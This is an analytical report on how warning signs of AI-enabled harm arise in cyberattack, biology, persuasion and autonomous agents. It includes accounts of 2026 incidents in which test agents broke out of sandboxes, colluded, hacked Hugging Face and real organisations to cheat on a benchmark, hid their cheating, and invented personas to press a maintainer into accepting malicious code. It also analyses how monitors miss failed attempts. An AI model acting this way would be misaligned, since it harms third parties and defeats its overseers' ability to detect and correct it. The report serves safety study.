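Even when each attacker faces a sharp line, harm across all attackers can grow gradually, but only if they lack different things. In a simple example, a hundred groups want to cause the same harm. Ten of them lack one thing they need, ten lack two, and so on up to ten. If AI supplies each group with one missing thing a year, ten more groups become able to attack each year, and the early attacks give warning of the later ones. But if all hundred groups lack the same single thing, they all become able to attack as soon as somebody supplies it.

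Musheno also points out that the height of a gate measures how difficult a harm is to cause, not how severe it is. The easiest harms to cause won't necessarily be the mildest, so an attacker may cause a catastrophe without causing smaller disasters first.

### Cyberattack

Of the four domains, cyberattack has the record in which harm grows most gradually. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Reported losses are only a small part of the total, which by one estimate is around $500 billion a year worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Because there are so many attacks to count, the effect of better AI models might first appear as an increase in ordinary fraud and theft.

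In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative model, nearly three-quarters of the extra harm from AI comes from common crimes such as phishing. They assumed this share rather than measuring it. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders, which they think is greatest against these crimes.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that developers' thresholds don't fit this gradual pattern. Most treat a model as safe below a certain level of ability and risky above it. Many also focus on new and extreme threats, such as an AI system that breaks into a fully patched company network by itself. A developer watching for those could miss a steady increase in ordinary attacks that was already shifting the balance against defenders.

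Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no line with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes with a probability attached to each possible state. For phishing, the causes might include how convincing the messages are, how many the filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. If new tests showed that filters were catching fewer messages, the network would update the probability of severe harm. This suits a danger that grows by degrees, but it requires data that often doesn't exist. Such networks also commonly record each stage as a success or failure, which leaves out partial success. Finally, the network doesn't determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a decision for society.

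Anterola and colleagues argue for a yes-or-no threshold as the lowest of several warning thresholds. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones at a rate clearly above zero, within a fixed computing budget. They think developers would find this threshold harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. Testers would have to set the number of attempts in advance, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

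The two proposals are compatible, since a clear line can give good warning even where harm grows gradually, as long as the line comes early enough to leave time for a response.

However, cyber harm could also rise suddenly, because many organisations use the same software. If each of a thousand companies has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, about ten will suffer one every year, and insurers will notice if the number rises. If all thousand instead rely on one program, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw that opens all of them, the average is still ten a year, but most years have no break-ins and a bad year has a thousand. A long record of small incidents is therefore little help in estimating the risk from a shared flaw.

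### Biology

In biology, physical stages act as gates. Anterola and colleagues treat the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances of completing each stage. Some stages depend mostly on information, which AI can supply, and others on materials and practical skill. If the physical stages together have a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), even perfect information can't raise the overall chance above 5%. But alternative routes weaken a gate. If an attacker has two independent ways past a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting past is 19% rather than 10%.

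The best direct evidence on physical work is the laboratory trial that Musheno mentions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual misuse filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

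Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. But the result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected (about 40% with AI and 19% without). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

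In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so AI helped them climb what Musheno calls the ladder, but hardly anyone in either group reached the gate.

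AISI's writing study, which Musheno also cites, found a much larger effect. AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) by 4.7 compared with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 doesn't multiply the chance of success by 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (another invented figure), 54% of the AI group would have succeeded.

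The two studies measured different things. AISI's graders check whether a written protocol leaves out anything essential, and a model can write most of such a protocol by itself. The people in the laboratory had to choose the right materials, work carefully with their hands and notice when something had gone wrong. Beginners often couldn't tell whether a model's answer was right, and the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

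The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. AISI's internal studies are more worrying for safety. AISI says novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded in growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

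Their trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratories become more automated.

Successful attacks could suddenly become more common if automation weakened several barriers at once. If an attack has three stages, each with a 10% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 0.1%. Raising each stage to 50% makes the overall chance 12.5%, which is 125 times higher. A rapid rise could therefore follow years with almost no successful attacks.

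Even if small attacks did happen first, they might be poor evidence of the danger of a large one. Suppose that 99 in every 100 biological attacks kill ten people and the other kills a million. The large attack would cause 99.9% of the deaths, but there would be an 82% chance that the first twenty attacks were all small.

Contagion is one reason to expect such extremes. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases, but if each infects 1.1, it can keep growing until immunity or control measures stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's chain reaction analogy fits epidemics very well, whether or not it fits AI.

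Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can say how much of the expected harm comes from extreme ones. Anterola and colleagues can compare their cyber estimates with real incidents, but they have no comparable set of incidents for biology. The objection is still strong enough that governments shouldn't wait for small biological attacks before acting. Laboratory trials that measure partial progress are a better source of warning.

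### Persuasion

Persuasion by AI may change beliefs gradually but events suddenly. Suppose AI propaganda causes one voter in a hundred to switch from the leading candidate to the other, which shifts the margin by two percentage points. The leader still wins if the original lead was ten points, but loses if it was one point. An experiment that measured the average change in opinion would find the same small effect in both cases.

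Polls show which elections are close, but it is much harder to know how near a society is to other tipping points, such as the level of distrust at which people stop following public health advice. Researchers could therefore measure persuasion accurately and still not know how much warning they had. Musheno notes that propaganda needs an audience. A large audience takes time to build, which may give people a chance to notice the propaganda, unless its target is a single powerful person.

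### Autonomous operation

For an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the sharpest line is probably whether a copy can keep itself running. AISI found that the best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep access to those machines.

An average score can hide this kind of weakness. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at three stages and 5% at the fourth would average 69%, but it would complete all four less than 4% of the time. If a later version raised the weak stage to 90%, the average would rise to 90% and the chance of completing all four would rise to 66%.

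After that, survival works much like contagion. If each copy makes an average of 0.8 new copies before somebody shuts it down or it runs out of money, one escaped copy would lead to about five copies in total, counting the first, and the outbreak would end by itself. At an average of 0.95, the total would be about 20. Above one, the number of copies could grow until people stopped the spread or the copies ran out of computers.

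This line is sharp, but there could still be signs that a model was approaching it, because escapes would last longer and involve more copies as the average got closer to one. That warning depends on gradual progress. If a single release raised the average from 0.8 to 1.2, people would not see the longer escapes that might have alerted them.

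## Whether failed attempts are noticed, and what the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 showed

An AI agent that escapes, runs for an hour and then stops because it has no money should alarm its developer, but only if somebody at the company finds out. The forum writers who expect clumsy early attempts to give warning are therefore assuming that those attempts will fail and that people will notice the failures before a later attempt succeeds.

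### How success can come first

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until something works. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and if it fails, somebody notices with probability *d*. A failure that nobody notices changes nothing, because the attacker simply tries again. What matters is whether the first success comes before the first noticed failure:

**chance that success comes first = s ÷ (s + d × (1 − s))**

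The table uses invented values for both probabilities.

| | People notice half of failures | People notice 1 in 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of attempts succeed | 10% | 51% |
| 30% of attempts succeed | 46% | 90% |

At the top left, people would see nine or ten failures, on average, before the first success, while at the bottom right they would usually see none. A better model can therefore shorten the warning even if detection doesn't get worse. When people notice half of all failures, increasing the success rate from 5% to 30% raises the chance of a first success without warning from 10% to 46%.

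A failed attempt also leads to action only if a monitoring system detects it, a person understands what it was, and somebody with authority acts. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, 20% of failures lead to action. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that one succeeds before any failure leads to action is then 21%, compared with 6% if every failure that the monitoring detected led to action.

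Delay has a similar effect. Suppose, in the top-left case, that news of a failure reaches the right people only after ten more attempts. The chance that at least one of those ten succeeds is 40%, so the overall chance that success comes first rises from 10% to 46%. Ten attempts might take a criminal gang months, but a group of AI agents could make them in minutes.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that everyone notices a success. Neither assumption is quite right. Some of the successful intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed.

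### Who would see a failure

More people are in a position to notice an attempted cyberattack than an attempt in any other domain. The company that provides the model can see an attacker's requests in its logs, and the people defending the target network can see the intrusion. Both groups' systems keep records automatically, so an investigator can find an attempt months later even if everyone missed it at the time. However, networks face so many ordinary attacks that defenders may block an AI system's attack without ever learning that an AI carried it out.

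In biology, almost nobody would notice an abandoned laboratory attempt. If the cells die or the DNA doesn't fit together, the person throws the material away, and there is no victim to report it. The model's provider may see suspicious questions, and a company that makes DNA to order may refuse a sale, but many failures would happen later, in the laboratory.

Even if a biological attack succeeded, investigators might not recognise that AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and working out whether somebody had used a model to design a pathogen would be harder still. The provider could search its records if it had kept them and the attacker hadn't spread the questions across several accounts.

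When a propaganda campaign fails to change anyone's mind, it has no visible effect beyond the posts themselves. Social media platforms can find fake accounts from how they behave, for instance when hundreds of them post the same text, but this shows only that a campaign exists, not whether it worked. Manipulation in a private conversation with a chatbot is even harder to detect, because the person being manipulated may not know it.

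For autonomous agents, it is mainly the developer who can notice failed attempts. Its staff can read everything an agent did, and often the reasoning the agent wrote out as it worked. These records are probably the best evidence in any domain, since they can show why an agent did something as well as what it did. But there are far too many for people to read them all, and only the developer has access to them, even though the results would embarrass it.

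### What open-weight models hide

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider has logs of what they asked it to do. How much this matters depends on who else is monitoring for attacks.

The table uses invented figures to show the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone notices a failed one. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and providers notice 30% of failed attempts in both cyber and biology. In cyber, network defenders also notice 30%, independently of providers, so the two together notice 51%. In biology, everyone other than the provider notices only 2%.

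| Domain | Provider can see the attempt | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 9% | 15% |
| Biology | 14% | 72% |

Losing the provider's ability to monitor use makes a modest difference in cyber but an enormous one in biology, where almost no one else would notice a failed attempt. The same problem would arise with an autonomous agent running on an open-weight model, because the developer could no longer monitor it and only the person running it, or its victims, might notice anything.

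Victims also struggle to work out what attacked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, a few days after the company stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model was involved, or even whether it was open-weight or a hosted model that somebody had tricked. OpenAI settled the question four days later from its own records. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, no company would have had such records.

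### Misuse that the provider caught

In 2025, Anthropic reported two major cases of people misusing its Claude models, an extortion campaign in August and an espionage campaign in November. In the extortion campaign, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) compares the two and notes that people were still closely directing the extortion campaign.

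Human operators did much less of the work in the later intrusion. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

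That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, without counting the most important decisions more heavily. People still chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. Outside security researchers doubted that the AI had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders needed to check its account or look for the same intruders.

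Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may also have made the campaign easier to detect, since an attacker that makes more errors has to make more attempts, but Anthropic says only that the sustained activity eventually revealed the campaign.

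The espionage campaign was a good warning about misuse by a skilled and well-funded group. It was weaker evidence about novices, who wouldn't have known which findings to distrust, although Anthropic expects less experienced groups to manage similar attacks eventually. It provided almost no evidence about loss of control, because Claude did what the operators asked after they lied to it about the purpose of the work.

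In both campaigns, the attackers had broken into real organisations by the time the public heard about them, so neither is a case of a failure giving warning before the first success. Both were still warning events, because people could contain the damage. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. It suspects that other leading models show the same pattern, but a group that had done the same with an open-weight model could have gone unreported.

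### Warnings that OpenAI's staff saw

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was different because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins two months earlier, when OpenAI was still training the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The table combines this timeline with the dates in OpenAI's longer technical report.

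| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet from a closed environment, and failed | No known reaction |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal server they had taken over | Staff took the server offline and fixed some of the flaws |
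| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No known reaction; cyber tests had resumed the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The first entry is the sort of failed attempt that ought to give warning. An agent tried to get out 18 days before others succeeded, and as far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody noticed at the time. After that, people saw signs about six weeks, then two weeks, then six days before the breach, and the problem was mostly that they didn't understand them.

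On 27 June the responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the internal server to pass messages to each other. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the server failed a week later, the managers in charge of the response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. They treated the event as a security fault and repaired it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

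The agents hid very little. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. That would have been enough time to stop the test if the people who got the alert had responded differently from those who got the one in June.

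Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion sooner than OpenAI, the developer. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports, from Hugging Face's own records, that the agents took about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face had cut off network access by the end of that period. OpenAI didn't detect anything suspicious until 19 July, and then only because agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped on 13 July, the link to OpenAI would have taken longer to find, although Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and would probably have made the connection eventually.

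Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The evidence about the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether people notice failed attempts, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

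### What the agents were after

The break-in was the agents' own misconduct, but their aim was to cheat on a very hard hacking test, not to escape human control for its own sake. They hoped to find the answers on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's records, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised messaging. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on any task in the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

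The work gained the agents nothing. They had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check for cheating.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it is strong evidence that agents can break into a real company without anyone directing them and can pool their efforts when their developer meant to keep them apart. The agents also tried to conceal their cheating by altering their outputs and message logs. OpenAI found that this never affected the logs its monitors see, and that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scoring program rather than human reviewers. A model trying to hide from people might have left a much less readable record.

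It is weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because the agents were working with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that its normal product settings can cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring mainly about released products, since a model inside a company may run without those settings.

The event doesn't fit neatly on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, which is based on the assumption that the effects of a test stay within the test. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the case also involved concealment and measurable harm to another company, both of which the institute lists at level 4.

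### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The three cases involved six runs, about one in 23,500, so a developer that runs enough tests can have serious incidents even when almost every run goes as planned.

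The intrusions went unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Two victims are too few to estimate a detection rate, since even if organisations noticed half of all intrusions, both would miss theirs a quarter of the time. Still, these break-ins succeeded, and successful break-ins ought to be easier to notice than failed ones.

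One attack was noticed, but only as malware. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose passwords it then collected. The registry's automatic defences removed the package, but nothing they detected showed that an AI agent taking a test had written it, so the removal didn't warn anyone about agents.

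Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, they did. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, concluded in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and kept attacking. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of data.
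- Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the whole thing.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the test.

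Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That explanation is fairly convincing for the research model but much less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. In two of the four runs, however, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases.

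These incidents are stronger evidence of weak defences at ordinary organisations than of the limits of AI ability. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, without needing a new or complicated flaw. The incidents are also a warning that a model can do real damage while following instructions if it mistakes real systems for an exercise. That danger falls somewhere between misuse and deliberate misconduct, because no person intended the harm and the models mostly believed they were still in the exercise.

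### A failed attempt that people stopped

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) experience came closest to the hopeful picture, in which people notice failed attempts before any succeed. Its *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none.

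In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

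This is also the only one of these five cases that provides much evidence about persuasion. The attempt was noticed because its target was an expert whose job was to be suspicious of other people's code. If the same fake identities had been used on someone with no reason to check, a failed attempt might have gone unreported, as failed persuasion often does, which makes it hard to study.

AISI noticed the behaviour fairly quickly. It began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. But the alert came from general network monitoring, which happened to pick up one of the agent's methods, and AISI had nothing watching the test itself. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Muncaster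 (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, that detection after the event won't be enough.

AISI's choices contributed to the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and set no explicit rules about what they could do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI isn't yet sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the incident is better evidence that agents can deceive strangers to finish a task than that they knowingly choose to.

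The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the companies of exaggerating to advertise their models. This is somewhat plausible for the 2025 campaigns, which the public knows about mainly from Anthropic. It is much less plausible for 2026, because Hugging Face, an outside victim, reported the break-in before OpenAI did, and AISI has no models to sell.

### How long the public waited

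A warning helps the rest of the world only once somebody publishes it. The waits varied from a day to two months or more.

| Case | Discovery by developer or tester | First public disclosure | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion using Claude | June 2025 | 27 August 2025 | Two to three months |
| Espionage using Claude | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About two months |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | One day |
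| Anthropic's three organisations | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Six days |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | One week |

Disclosure was much faster for agents' misconduct than for misuse. One reason may be that publishing early can alert the people responsible for misuse. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them and working with the authorities, and early publication could have alerted the group. The publication dates for the two 2025 campaigns come from Anthropic and its summary of the espionage case, and the date of AISI's post comes from Cyber Daily.

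The organisations involved in the agent cases were also under more pressure to publish. Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI found the connection, and Anthropic and AISI reported similar incidents after a competitor or partner had admitted to one. Five cases are too few to show which of these reasons mattered most, or whether a company that discovered the first such incident, with no outside victim, would have published within a week.

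A quick first disclosure can also leave out the most useful information. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and updated the announcement on 29 July, but it didn't publish its full account of the earlier signs until 26 August, three months after an internal team had first seen agents reaching the internet. Other developers could have used those months to check their own tests. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% in three months.

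An incident can go unnoticed for longer than it takes to disclose once found. Anthropic took six days to publish, but its earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. It found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so the chance of detection had depended less on the models than on whether anybody searched.

This makes it hard to infer a trend from the number of reported incidents. Within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed serious misconduct by agents. Some of the behaviour went back to April and May, and the disclosures clustered partly because one led others to check, so their timing does not show a sudden change in how models behave. A developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report, and to the public it would have looked safer than Anthropic.

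## How fast defences adapt in each field

A warning gives people time to strengthen their defences as well as restrain the model. Better defences raise the closing threshold, so a warning interval can lengthen after it has begun.

Suppose that AI ability doubles every four months and has to double six times to get from the opening threshold to the closing one. With fixed defences, the interval is 24 months. If defenders also double the closing level at a steady rate, then:

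**warning interval = doublings between thresholds ÷ (1 ÷ doubling time of ability − 1 ÷ doubling time of defence)**

| Time defenders take to double the closing level (invented) | Warning interval |
|---|---|
| Defences never improve | 24 months |
| 12 months | 36 months |
| 8 months | 48 months |
| 4 months or less | Never closes |

Even defences that improve at a third of the speed of AI add a year to the warning interval. A late start reduces that gain. If the defenders who need 12 months per doubling do nothing for the first year, the interval is 30 months instead of 36.

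In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) separate measures that change AI systems from measures that change everything around them, and sort the second kind by when they take effect. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, the company can avoid some attacks by hiding staff contact details, defend against the rest by training people to recognise them, and limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that they work. They also note that adaptation can be slow, as societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

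### The adaptation buffer

Defenders often get some notice because the most capable models are private at first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She doubts that this could work for long, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. A government would have to watch a growing number of people and would catch fewer of them. She does support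 delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, since this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start sooner.

In cyber, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the buffer by comparing open-weight models with closed ones on the same hacking tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On whole simulated attacks, it matched a model that was nearly seven months old. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a lag of 4 to 7 months is roughly one doubling.

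The size of the lag depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, covered a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts, only about three months after any model had first done so. But it averaged 17 steps, close to the best average from February. In a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

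The open models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

However, attackers don't have to wait for open weights, and for those who use closed models directly the buffer may be close to zero. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude itself. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that some of the attackers reach models through illegal resellers.

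### How long defensive work takes

The next table compares examples of defensive work with AISI's lag of four to seven months. The patching time comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the installation time is a Red Hat executive's estimate in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes the British programme.

| Defensive work | Field | Time |
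|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | Cyber | 2 weeks on average |
| Installing a critical patch at a Fortune 500 company | Cyber | Over 40 days on average |
| Building the UK's automated national cyber defence | Cyber | 5 years (planned) |
| First Covid-19 vaccine, from published genome to UK approval | Biology | Nearly 11 months |
| Rerunning Malawi's flawed 2019 presidential election | Persuasion | 13 months |
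| Stopping AISI's tests after staff noticed misconduct | Autonomy | About 1 hour |

On these averages, defenders could write and install a patch in about two months, well within the cyber buffer. If the lag were the same in biology and persuasion, the vaccine and the new election would both arrive too late. But the lag may differ, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

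### Cyberattack: many flaws found, fewer fixed

The two-week average also makes patching look faster than the full record does. When Anthropic published the average in May 2026, maintainers (the people who look after open-source software, often unpaid) had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. The average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the ones that take longest.

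Anthropic had started Project Glasswing the month before. It lets selected companies use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. Within weeks, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The best-measured result is from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

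Patching has gone less well in open-source software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some of them unreviewed, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of the report's sharp tone. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because the lower one covers only entries that the public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Neither includes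 flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. The higher count is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count most of the reported flaws remain open.

The reports also take up maintainers' time. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. A faster search can therefore weaken defence if it produces more reports than the few people who do the repairs can handle.

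Companies that repair their own code move faster. Anthropic's business customers used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 to give approved defenders more permissive models (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation*, 2026). OpenAI says that by June people had marked more than 70,000 of its scanning tool's findings as fixed. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

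A published patch protects only those who install it. It can put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted in The Hacker News, claims that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. If he is right, large companies may be in more danger during the forty-odd days they take to install a patch than in the weeks before its release.

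Defenders can shorten that exposure by preparing before they announce a flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, in which partners had protections ready by the announcement. But two groups had found the flaws independently, so a criminal could also have found them during that time.

Some systems can't be repaired this way. Older industrial equipment may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security controls, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Its owners have to disconnect it, add other protection around it or replace it, which in a power station could take years.

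According to techUK, most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak passwords or deception, and the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September used no new flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign of hype, but attackers may not need new flaws while the old ones still work. Basic measures such as a second login check would probably protect most victims more than finding another thousand flaws would.

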